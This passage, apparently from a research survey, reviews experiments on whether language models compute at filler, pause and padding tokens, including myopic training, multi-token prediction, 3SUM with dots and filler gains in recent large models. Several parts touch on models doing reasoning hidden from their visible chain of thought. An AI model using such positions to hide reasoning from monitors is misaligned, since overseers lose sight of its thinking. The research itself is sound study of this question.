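With inputs of up to eight digits, models from both kinds of training could multiply short numbers but failed on the longest ones. They differed greatly on problems in between, such as four-digit by eight-digit products, where the ordinary model got 99% right and the myopic model 26%. With the same architecture, the gap in loss on ordinary text was only 0.12, so average loss on web text is evidently a poor guide to how much a model needs the gradient from future losses for calculation.

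Wu and colleagues next asked whether a model can use the padding itself. Both numbers now had at most five digits, and they padded each number either to five digits or to ten. For two full five-digit numbers, padding to ten adds five zeros after each. The zeros after the second number could help, because by then the model has read both numbers and has not yet started to answer. They carry no information, but the model can compute there, as it can at the dots in Pfau and colleagues' experiment. The extra zeros in the answer can't help, because they come after all the digits that matter.

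| Digits in the two numbers | Ordinary, padded to 10 | Myopic, padded to 5 | Myopic, padded to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| 4 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 5 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

Wu and colleagues report that the ordinary model did better with the longer padding than with the shorter, while the myopic model did much worse, falling from 39% to 5% on the hardest products. In their explanation, the next token after a padding zero is usually another zero, so myopic training does not reward computing anything else there. The longer input also makes it harder for attention to find the relevant digits. Ordinary models face the same difficulty, but the gains from the extra positions evidently outweigh it.

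The result fits the idea that models learn to use empty positions through the future-loss gradient. But the only evidence is accuracy. Wu and colleagues did not report what the hidden states at the zeros contained, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the multiplication the ordinary model did at those positions.

### Separate positions for prediction and memory

Monea and colleagues hypothesise that predicting the next token and storing information for later compete for the same hidden states, and that a model will predict better if it does the two at different positions.

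One method inserts a learned token, called a predict token, after every token of the text. The sequence $x_1, x_2, x_3$ becomes $x_1, \rho_1, x_2, \rho_2, x_3, \rho_3$, and the model predicts $x_2$ at $\rho_1$, $x_3$ at $\rho_2$, and so on. The loss mask is 0 at text tokens and 1 at predict tokens, so the computation at a text token is trained only through the loss at later positions that attend to it.

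The loss mask alone would not separate the two jobs, because later positions could still use the predict positions as memory. Monea and colleagues prevent most of this use with an attention mask. Every position can attend to all input positions up to its own, but only to the most recent predict positions, normally the last 64. If the window were a single token, the input position for $x_3$ could attend to $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ and $\rho_2$, while $\rho_3$ could attend to the same four positions and itself. Once a predict position leaves the window, the model deletes that position's keys and values from the KV cache.

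The separation is incomplete because, within the window, predict positions still get some gradient from future losses, and the two kinds of position share all their weights. A small window worked better than no window.

The extra tokens also give the model more computation per word, which could improve it without any separation. Monea and colleagues trained two other designs to check this:

- **Double memory** keeps the keys and values of every predict position permanently. If the separated model were better only because it had more room to store things, this design should match or beat it.
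- **Delayed state** has the same amount of computation as the separated model and the same size of permanent cache, but it stores the predict positions permanently and lets the input positions expire. Prediction and memory therefore share the same positions again. If the gain came only from an additional step of computation, this design should do as well.

All four designs were trained on 20 billion tokens of educational web text, with contexts of 4,096 tokens. The table gives the loss on text held out from training.

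| Parameters | Standard | Double memory | Delayed state | Separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.073 | 3.086 | 3.065 |
| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.829 | 2.810 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.610 | 2.611 | 2.591 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.495 | 2.491 | 2.470 |
| 1.678 billion | 2.458 | 2.411 | 2.410 | 2.390 |

The separated model had the lowest loss at every size. At the largest size, its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 66.3%, compared with 63.2% for the standard transformer. The standard transformer needed about 2.6 times as many training tokens to reach the same loss, though each training step of the separated model takes up to twice as long. Most of these results come from one run per design, but Monea and colleagues repeated the comparison three times with the 131-million-parameter model and found the differences statistically significant.

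They stress that the advantage over the standard transformer grows with size, from 0.042 to 0.068. But the advantage over the delayed-state design stays at about 0.02 across all five sizes. So the part of the improvement that grows with scale seems to come from the additional computation, while separation adds a small, steady amount. Separation had a larger effect on four other collections of text, where the separated model beat the delayed-state one by 0.05 to 0.10, without a clear trend. Wu and colleagues also measured a benefit of 0.02 when they relieved GPT-2 of preparing for later positions. The models and data are too different to make much of the match, but neither experiment suggests that the two jobs compete severely on ordinary text.

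Monea and colleagues checked that the design moved the gradient as intended. For each position, they divided the size of the gradient from a loss up to 512 tokens ahead by the size of the gradient from the immediate prediction. At every distance, the separated model's ratio was higher than a standard transformer's at input positions and lower at predict positions. They also restricted the finished models' permanent memory to the last 64 tokens. This degraded the separated model's performance 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as the delayed-state model's. Input positions that received more gradient from future losses had evidently learned to store more of the information needed for later predictions.

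### Scoring a position on tokens further ahead

In multi-token prediction, the model has several output heads, each a final layer that turns the same hidden state into probabilities. At position $t$, the first head predicts the next token, the second head predicts the one after that, and so on up to $k$ tokens ahead:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} \log p_{\theta,m}(x_{t+m} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

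With $k = 1$, this is ordinary training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, made the method widely known, and other developers have adopted it since.

Multi-token prediction adds the loss for predicting a later token to an earlier position's own loss. The gradient from this added term reaches the earlier position directly through that position's own layers, without strengthening the gradient that travels back from later positions through keys and values.

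In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the method on puzzles that require planning. After training, they used only the first head, so every model generated its answer one token at a time.

In the star graph puzzle, several paths lead away from a start node, and the model must write the path that reaches a given end node. Only the first step is difficult, because each later node has a single way forward. In ordinary training the model sees the correct path so far, so it can predict all the later nodes by following the edges and never learns to choose the right first step. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, models trained this way stayed at 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, however much data they had. Models trained to predict one additional token reached 100% accuracy with half a million examples.

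A shortcut in the training data can't be the whole explanation, because multi-token prediction also helped on binary trees, where the path forks at every step. Ordinary models learned to plan on these trees as data or parameters increased, but they usually still did worse than models trained with multi-token prediction, especially when either was scarce.

Huang and colleagues also tested Countdown and 3-SAT. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97. One solution is (97 − 40) ÷ (14 − 11), and a model can hardly know to start with 97 − 40 unless it has already worked out the rest. In 3-SAT, the model must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause of a logical formula is true. The figures are percentages of test problems solved, averaged over three runs.

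| Tokens predicted at each position | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 60.27 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 60.36 | 28.17 |
| 3 | 63.20 | 69.50 |
| 4 | 62.09 | 63.10 |
| 5 | 62.75 | 82.83 |
| 6 | 63.17 | 82.00 |
| 7 | 64.93 | 87.47 |

The improvement is very large on 3-SAT, but irregular and under five points on Countdown. On both tasks, the model has to find most of the solution before it writes the first token of its answer, so the improvement is in hidden computation.

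### Learning to work backwards from the goal

To explain the result, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a star graph with two paths of three nodes. One of their examples has the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, followed by the end node, 0, and the start node, 3:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

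The correct path is 3, 6, 0, so at position 10 the model must predict 6. A model trained with two-token prediction finds it by working backwards. In the first layer, position 10 copies the end node, 0, from the token before it. Position 4, which contains the 0 of the edge 6→0, also copies 6 from the token before it. In the second layer, position 10 searches the list of edges for the 0 it copied, finds position 4, and retrieves the 6 stored there. The second layer also learns to ignore position 9, which contains a 0 but isn't part of an edge.

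A model trained only on the next token could represent this solution, but training moves it away from the solution. The second layer initially spreads its attention evenly over all positions, so the loss on 6 trains the first layer to attend to any position that might hold the answer. Position 9 never does, because it always contains the end node. Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient in this setting reduces the attention to the preceding token that the solution needs.

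The second head has to predict 0, the token after next, which is always at position 9. In the simplified model, this head reads the first layer's output directly, so the gradient from its loss bypasses the untrained second layer and trains the first layer to attend one position back. Once the first layer does this reliably, the second layer only has to learn to match nodes.

This is also an example of circuit sharing. Only position 10 needs to attend to the previous position to predict 0. But the proof assumes that attention depends on the distance between two positions, with the same weights everywhere, so position 4 learns to attend to the previous position too. This stores the 6 where the second layer can retrieve it.

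The proof also assumes, for simplicity, that some of the first layer's weights are fixed at zero and that the second layer is trained only after the first is frozen. But Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer, on graphs with five paths of five nodes. It is still an open question whether multi-token prediction teaches large language models to plan in the same way.

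### Evidence at larger scale

The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 2024 still appears to be the largest anyone has trained myopically. Blocking the gradient takes little extra computation, but a clean test on a large model would require a full pretraining run, and the resulting model would be worse than one trained normally.

*Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (2026) blocks the gradient for a different purpose, to examine what a base model leaves in its KV cache. It freezes the model and trains a small set of additional weights that are active only at the question and answer, so the loss cannot change what earlier positions store, either through keys and values or through shared weights. This method can show what an existing model has stored, but not how the model would have developed without gradients from later losses.

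In video generation, blocking the gradient can save memory. *Self Gradient Forcing* (2026) compares a method that treats the cache of earlier frames as fixed with one that lets later losses train how the model writes that cache. Simply turning the gradient on exhausted the available memory. Generating the video without gradients first, then recomputing the cached states in a second pass, raised peak memory from 79 to 87 gigabytes and training time by about 13%. The extra memory and training time therefore need not prevent such experiments, at least for video models.

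Studies of trained language models suggest that the models look ahead only a short way. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu et al., 2026) found that hidden states generally contain limited information about the later course of a chain of thought, and that predictions made from those states quickly become less accurate for tokens further ahead. This is consistent with the small myopia gap on web text, but the study did not change the gradient.

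None of these experiments measures how the future-loss gradient affects a model that writes long reasoning. Wu and colleagues' language tests used 64 tokens of text, and Monea and colleagues tested general language modelling and short benchmark questions. The effects were largest on multiplication and 3-SAT, where the model must calculate before it answers and has no room to write down its steps. A model that can write down its steps can also carry results forward in the text, so it may depend less on computation done in advance at earlier positions.

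## Can models learn to compute on pause and filler tokens?

Wu and colleagues' multiplication model improved when the numbers had extra zeros, apparently because it learned to calculate at those positions. Two experiments from 2023 and 2024 tested this more directly by adding tokens with no content, pause tokens in one and dots in the other. The experiments also differed in where the loss was placed.

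### Pause tokens

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think Before You Speak*, added one new token to the vocabulary, the pause token. Its learned embedding makes up about a millionth of the model's parameters. They inserted pauses at random places in the pretraining text and left out the loss wherever the next token was a pause:

$$L = \sum_{t \notin S} \ell_t, \qquad S = \{t : x_{t+1} \text{ is a pause}\}$$

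They wanted the pauses only to delay the model's output, and saw no point in teaching it to write them.

This rule keeps the loss on some pauses. In the sum `3 + 4 + 5 = P P 12`, where P is a pause, the equals sign at position 6 and the first pause at position 7 have no loss, because the next token is a pause. The second pause, at position 8, has a loss for predicting `12` at position 9. A run of pauses therefore moves the loss for the next real token from the token before the run to the last pause in it.

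In pretraining, Goyal and colleagues inserted pauses at 10% of the 2,048 positions in each sequence. If the pauses fall independently, about nine in ten come directly before a real token and so have their own loss. In fine-tuning, they added 10 or 50 pauses after the question. Only the last pause predicts part of the answer, so the other 9 or 49 receive gradient only from losses at later positions.

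They pretrained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, with and without pauses. The pauses counted towards the 200 billion, so the models trained with them saw about 10% less real text. They then fine-tuned each model on nine tasks, again with and without pauses. The table gives the 1-billion-parameter model's scores on three of these tasks, using 10 or 50 pauses, whichever scored better. SQuAD tests whether a model can answer questions from a passage, CommonSenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

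| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | SQuAD | CommonSenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 36.4 | 26.9 | 7.5 |
| Standard | Pauses | 40.2 | 28.8 | 6.9 |
| Pauses | Standard | 38.4 | 27.7 | 7.7 |
| Pauses | Pauses | 55.9 | 34.8 | 8.5 |

With pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning, the model beat a model trained the standard way on eight of the nine tasks. The gain on SQuAD is 19.5 points by these figures, though the paper's abstract reports 18. Pauses in fine-tuning alone had a weaker and less consistent effect, and slightly lowered the score on GSM8K. Goyal and colleagues suggest that standard pretraining makes a model "quick" in its computations, so it can't make full use of pauses introduced only in fine-tuning.

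The evidence that pauses help with reasoning is weak. The gain on GSM8K was one point with 10 pauses, when the standard deviation between runs was 0.9, and only 0.2 points with 50 pauses. The 130-million-parameter model gained on six tasks but did not show the large improvement on SQuAD. Goyal and colleagues suggest that extra positions let a model divide its attention more finely over a passage, which would help more with reading than with calculation.

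The models also came to depend on the pauses. A model trained with 10 pauses still worked well when given 5 to 25, but a model that had pauses in both stages did far worse when given none. The loss mask may explain part of this drop. In fine-tuning, a pause always followed the last token of the question, so the loss never trained the model to begin its answer right after the question.

### A 3SUM problem worked by hand

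Pfau and colleagues used ordinary dots instead of a special token. Their task, called 3SUM, is to find three tuples that sum to zero modulo 10, and it splits into independent parts. One of their examples has the tuples A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. One can solve it by adding every pair and looking for a third tuple that brings the total to 00.

| Dot | Pair | Sum | Tuple needed | In the list? |
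|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B | 11 | 99 | No |
| 2 | A + C | 74 | 36 | No |
| 3 | A + D | 28 | 82 | No |
| 4 | B + C | 83 | 27 | Yes, D |
| 5 | B + D | 37 | 73 | Yes, C |
| 6 | C + D | 90 | 10 | Yes, B |

The answer is "true", because B, C and D sum to 00. A transformer can compute all six rows at once. In one layer, each dot attends to its own two tuples and stores their sum in its hidden state. In the next layer, each dot searches the list for a tuple that brings this sum to 00. The position that predicts the answer then only has to check whether any dot found such a tuple.

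A list of twelve tuples has 66 pairs. Without dots, the model has to do the computation for all of them in the hidden states at the twelve tuples and at the answer. Pfau and colleagues' model, with four layers and 34 million parameters, could do this with six tuples but needed the dots with twelve. The model without dots made five times as many passes through the training data, so too little training does not explain its failure.

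They also tested whether the answer depended on computation done at the dots. They took a model trained on inputs of fourteen tuples, froze all but its last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer using only some of the 184 dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. This fits the pairwise method, since fourteen tuples make only 91 pairs. On an easier version that the model could solve without filler, 2% of the dots were enough for perfect accuracy.

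A second task, 2SUM-Transform, prevented the model from working ahead while it read the input. The model had to count the pairs of numbers that sum to zero, but a random shift disguised every digit, and only the last input token specified the shift. The filler was the disguised input repeated, with a dot after each item. The best of five models reached 93.6% with filler and 78.7% without. Written reasoning, which listed the original numbers, reached 95.1%, so filler gave about 90% of the benefit of writing the numbers out.

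### Dots alone were not enough

In the successful 3SUM runs, only half the training sequences contained dots. The other half had the pair sums written out, in the same order for every problem. For the example above, the text between the problem and its answer would be `11 74 28 83 37 90`.

When Pfau and colleagues trained only on sequences with dots, accuracy on fourteen tuples stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than answering immediately. Mixed training produced weights that solve the problem with dots, but the loss on the answer did not produce them in these runs.

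They also tried mixing the dots with another kind of written reasoning, closer to how a person might work. This reasoning adds the first digits of each triple and continues to the next digit only if they sum to zero. In the example, only B, C and D pass the first check, so the text would cover only that triple. This takes less writing, but whether each step appears depends on the previous result.

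This kind of serial reasoning did not transfer to the dots. In eight of nine runs, the model did no better with dots than without them. The exception, a run on ten tuples, passed 95% but still reached 93% with only a tenth of the dots, so it can hardly have needed them.

### Circuit sharing as a possible explanation

Circuit sharing could explain why the written pair sums helped, although Pfau and colleagues did not test this. In a sequence with written sums, the loss at the position that predicts the sum of A and B trains the model to attend to A and B and add them. The model uses the same weights on sequences with dots, so it may do the same addition at the corresponding dot, even though the loss there only trains it to predict another dot. If so, the loss on the answer only has to train the model to use sums that are already in the hidden states.

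The two failures fit this interpretation. When the model trains on dots alone, no position has a loss on a pair sum, so it has to learn the additions, the search and the final check together from the answer's gradient alone. When it trains on serial examples, it learns from written steps, but many of those steps depend on earlier results in the text. A row of dots contains no such results, so the same computation would not work there.

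General practice in arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because the serial examples also contain sums modulo 10. But the parallel examples may have helped in some other way, such as by teaching the model to store the tuples in a form that is easier to compare. One could test circuit sharing directly by using separate weights for the sequences with dots, as Rofin and colleagues did for the two parts of their artificial tasks. If circuit sharing is responsible, accuracy with dots should fall to about 71%.

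### Where the loss falls in the two designs

The sum from earlier shows how the two designs differ. The mask below covers positions 6 to 10, from the equals sign to the last empty token.

| Design | Text | Mask at positions 6 to 10 | Loss after some training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | `3 + 4 + 5 = P P P P 12` | 0 0 0 0 1 | Only on `12` |
| Dots | `3 + 4 + 5 = . . . . 12` | 1 1 1 1 1 | Near zero on the dots, larger on `12` |

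Because the loss on a row of dots soon falls close to zero, the two masks give nearly the same training signal at positions 6 to 9.

In both designs, anything useful the model learns to do at the first three empty positions must come from the loss on `12` or from losses in other texts. Goyal and colleagues' pretraining supplied plenty of useful losses in other texts, because most pauses came directly before a real token, which the model had to predict at the pause. In Pfau and colleagues' experiment, the useful losses in other texts came from the written pair sums.

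### What extra positions can and cannot compute

Filler tokens add positions but no layers. Complexity theory describes what this allows by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on. Because the depth is fixed, a long input gets no more successive steps than a short one.

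In a single pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. Pfau and colleagues point out that adding dots doesn't change this as long as the number of dots grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, because the dots make the circuit wider but not deeper.

In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that transformers with enough filler tokens can solve every problem in TC⁰. They write the problem as a logical formula and assign each filler token one combination of values for the variables. The formula for 3SUM is true if there are three positions whose tuples sum to zero. Each position is a variable, so a list of twelve tuples needs 12³ = 1,728 filler tokens. The model checks each combination at its token, then uses attention to determine whether any check succeeded. The pairwise method needs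 only 66 dots because attention also finds the third tuple, but the general method works for any formula of this kind.

Such proofs describe idealised transformers, and small changes in the assumptions often change the results. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that what a transformer with filler can compute depends mainly on its depth and the precision of its numbers, and much less on the type of attention or the width of the hidden states. If the precision stays fixed as inputs get longer, transformers with filler can solve only the problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits use only AND, OR and NOT gates.

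These results don't by themselves show that transformers need the filler. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that transformers with fixed precision need pauses to solve some problems in AC⁰. They could not prove the same for precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Such a proof would require showing that certain problems need very large TC⁰ circuits, and existing results in complexity theory were not strong enough.

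Unlike pause tokens, written reasoning increases the number of layers a computation can pass through in sequence. Goyal and colleagues' larger model had 24 layers, so an answer after 50 pauses still came from 24 successive layers of computation. After 50 tokens of written reasoning, it could come from up to about 50 × 24 = 1,200 successive layers. Deciding whether two points in a network are connected probably requires such depth, though this rests on a standard conjecture of complexity theory.

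A model can also gain depth by repeating the same layers, as GPT-6 Astra reportedly does. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with filler can solve the network problem if the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the input length. If a similar conjecture holds, written reasoning is still more powerful than filler combined with repeated layers, but it is slower because the model has to produce the tokens one after another.

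### Parity needed a loss on the pauses

Proofs of this kind show that suitable weights exist, but don't show that training will find them. For example, London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers on parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. With loss only on the answer, no model did better than chance at any tested length from 20 to 300 bits, with or without pauses.

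They then added a loss at every pause. At the first pause, the model had to predict whether the input contained at least one 1, at the second whether it contained at least two, and so on. The string 1011 has three 1s, so the correct outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The model can get the parity by alternately adding and subtracting these outputs: 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, which means the number of 1s is odd.

With this help, models with pauses learned parity well. Models without pauses fell to chance accuracy by the time inputs reached 100 bits, even though they also had extra labels, which gave the parity of the bits read so far. Removing the causal mask, so that every position could read the whole input, gave nearly perfect accuracy up to about 200 bits, but the models with pauses did better. London and Kanade conclude that pauses help partly because they come after the input and can read all of it,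 while most input positions can read only part of it.

Each pause in this experiment has a meaningful loss of its own, so for training purposes the pauses are no longer empty. In both parity and 3SUM, the extra positions were useful only when training also included a loss on suitable intermediate results. London and Kanade think this limits the danger that models will hide reasoning in such tokens, because most training data contains serial reasoning, not steps that a model could do in parallel. But their evidence comes from very small models trained on one task. Intermediate results can also come from internalisation, a type of training that starts with written steps and gradually replaces them with padding.

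### Letting the model choose when to answer

In standard pause training, the model doesn't choose where the pauses go or how many there are. *Catch Your Breath* (Galashov, Jones and colleagues, 2025) lets the model decide how much of each delay to use. It puts up to three pauses after every real token. At each of these positions, the model can either predict the next real token or output "don't know" and wait for the next pause.

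Suppose there is only one pause. The model gives "don't know" a probability of $d$ at the real token. If it answers there, it gives the correct next token a probability of $p_1$, and if it waits for the pause, $p_2$. The loss is then

$$\ell = -\log\big((1-d)\,p_1 + d\,p_2\big)$$

If $p_2$ is larger than $p_1$, training increases $d$, so the model learns to wait when waiting helps. The value of $d$ also determines how strongly the token trains each position. With $d = 0.75$, the gradient on $p_2$ is three times that on $p_1$. The model thus learns part of the loss placement, whereas standard pause training uses $-\log p_2$, which puts all of the loss on the last pause.

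Galashov and colleagues fine-tuned Google's open model Gemma 3 4B on web text in three ways. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss, and lower is better. The other columns show the percentage of correct answers. Before the GSM8K test, they also trained each model on GSM8K problems, and each model wrote out its reasoning.

| Training | Perplexity | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K |
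|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 10.67 | 24.68 | 49.16 | 47.60 |
| Three pauses, loss on the last | 10.36 | 24.74 | 52.70 | 53.16 |
| Three pauses, model chooses | 10.13 | 27.94 | 54.00 | 53.91 |

Most of the improvement on GSM8K came from having pauses at all. Choosing when to answer added 0.75 points, a small but statistically significant gain over ten runs. HellaSwag is less informative because two of the three models scored no better than guessing among its four options.

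Adding pauses only in fine-tuning can evidently help, contrary to what Goyal and colleagues found. Galashov and colleagues suggest their results differ because they put pauses after every token instead of only a few, gave the first, second and third pauses different embeddings, and assigned all the pauses in a run the same position number. The earlier failure may therefore be due more to how the pauses were added than to limits on what a pretrained model can learn.

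The model did not use all the time it had, even though there was no penalty for waiting. It answered quickly after fragments such as "didn" and "wasn", where the next token is obvious, and often waited after plural nouns. When Galashov and colleagues forced it to answer early at random, its predictions became much worse. They take this as evidence that the benefit comes from control over when to answer.

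An earlier method, DIT, puts pauses before tokens to which the model gives a low probability. Galashov and colleagues object that a token can have a low probability either because the model needs more computation or because the text is unpredictable at that point, like the next digit in a random list. Their own loss can in principle distinguish these cases, because a pause before a random digit doesn't make $p_2$ larger than $p_1$.

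### Pauses between reasoning steps

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, compared several places to put the same number of pauses. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems, and left the pauses out of the loss unless otherwise noted in the table. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and four code benchmarks.

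| Place of the pauses | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 51.38 | 65.17 |
| After the question | 50.53 | 66.60 |
| At random places in the solution | 49.71 | 65.34 |
| Before unlikely tokens (DIT) | 46.36 | 66.90 |
| Between reasoning steps or lines of code | 53.85 | 67.70 |
| Same places, with loss on the pauses | 51.29 | 64.88 |

Only placing pauses between steps and excluding them from the loss improved both averages by more than a fraction of a point. This method raised the average mathematics score by 1.7 to 6.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning for all six models tested. But for the model in the table, most of that gain comes from AMC23, a set of 40 contest problems on which it solved four more. The average gain over the other four benchmarks is only 0.6 points.

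In the last row of the table, adding a loss on the pauses removed the entire gain, which complicates the idea that the loss on a predictable token hardly matters. The pauses here come at the ends of steps in ordinary text, so predicting them is harder than continuing a row of dots. The loss also trains the model to write a pause where it would otherwise have started the next step.

Kim and colleagues looked for the effect of the mask in the hidden state at the full stop before each pause. In ordinary fine-tuning, this position has to predict the first word of the next step. A pause takes over that job, which could leave the hidden state at the full stop free to hold other information. They fine-tuned a smaller Qwen3 model on artificial arithmetic problems and used linear probes to look for the answers to individual steps:

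| Training | Answer to this step | Answer to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 18.2% | 7.5% |
| No pauses | 13.3% | 6.2% |
| Pauses without loss | 28.2% | 10.4% |
| Pauses with loss | 27.0% | 9.4% |

The increase is consistent across three runs, and most of it comes from the position of the pauses rather than the mask. But the probes read the final layer, which no later position can attend to, so the result shows that the full stop's hidden state changed but not that the model used the extra information in later steps. Ordinary fine-tuned models might hold just as much of this information in lower layers and drop it near the top, where they have to produce the next word.

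Kim and colleagues also propose that pauses protect what a model already knows, which could explain their benefit without any extra computation. They trained a small transformer to continue number sequences under one rule and then trained it on another. The model learned the second rule equally well with and without pauses, but its loss on the first rule rose to about 6 nats without pauses and only 1.5 with them. Better benchmark scores after pause training may therefore come partly from less forgetting, so they don't prove that the model computes at the pauses.

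### A large model that did not learn it

Training a large model to use filler has also failed. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tried reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-235B. Reinforcement learning gave the model strong preferences about which filler tokens to use, but neither method produced a lasting benefit from filler at test time.

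Yet *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that several open-weight models gain from filler without any training for it. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found a small gain in OLMo-2, a model with published training checkpoints, but it appeared only near the end of pretraining.

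## Do current large models compute on filler tokens without being trained to?

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with dots and found no benefit, according to *Reading Between the Dots*. In other tests that year, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not benefit either, but GPT-4 gained about ten points on GSM8K.

Many newer models answer better after filler, without any known training to use it. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had 17 models answer mathematics problems immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and the problem, followed by a line of filler numbers counting up from 1 and the word "Answer:".

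The main test set had 907 mostly easy competition problems. Greenblatt put it together because Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80–90% of some better-known sets without reasoning, regardless of difficulty, which suggests it had memorised the answers. On the new set, Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems without filler and 51% after counting to 300. On generated arithmetic with five to seven operations, its accuracy rose from 47% without filler to 59% after counting to 100.

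The kind of filler hardly mattered for Opus 4.5. It scored 50% on the competition problems with rows of dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum. Repeating the problem worked about as well. Like filler, the repeats contain no new information but add positions where the model can attend to the whole problem. The table shows what percentage of the competition problems some of the models solved.

| Model | Problem once | Followed by counting to 300 | Problem five times |
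|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 24.8 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |

The gains from counting are far larger than chance would explain for the top three models and borderline significant for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5.2. The other four models show no significant gain, so GPT-4's earlier improvement did not reappear on these problems. Filler can also lower accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53% to 32% on the arithmetic after counting to 100, although repeating the problem raised its accuracy to 68%. Opus 4 lost about half its gain on the competition problems when the count was extended to 3,000.

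### Does the prompt only signal that the question is hard?

Models are sensitive to wording, so the filler might have worked as a hint that the question was hard or that a correct answer mattered. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5 by changing what the prompt said about the numbers:

| Prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Filler, described as extra space to process the problem | 51.1% |
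| Filler without any description | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| The description, but no filler | 45.8% |

The improvement came from the filler tokens, since telling the model it would have extra space did almost nothing without them. This rules out the simplest version of the hint explanation, but it doesn't show what the model does at the extra positions.

Greenblatt also points out that many of the competition problems depend on arithmetic, so filler may help only with that. A follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026), makes this less likely. It used questions that chain facts together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three such steps from 18% to 34%.

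### Four tasks with known intermediate results

Outside researchers can't examine the hidden states of Claude or Gemini. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks therefore used two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose tasks whose intermediate results they knew, so they could look for those results at the filler positions. The table gives percentage accuracy without and with filler.

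| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54 → 72 | – |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79? | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

The equations also contained irrelevant variables, and Kimi K2 received an easier version. DeepSeek V3's gain of three points on the sum of two facts is the net result of larger changes in both directions. In one comparison, filler corrected about 9% of the answers, so it must also have made many previously correct answers wrong.

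Filler placed before the question gave no benefit. This is consistent with the model computing on the filler tokens, since those positions can't attend to a question that comes later. Scrambled numbers or letters helped less than ordered ones, by about ten points on the task with one fact. The effect is not universal among large models. A Qwen3 model with 480 billion parameters gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

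In these tests, the prompt supplied the filler. Brauer and colleagues also asked Kimi K2.5, a successor trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing, to write its own filler and not to reason in words. It followed the format in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, it solved 29% of the equation problems without filler, 39% after writing 25 dots and 46% after counting to 25.

### Where the answer position gets its information

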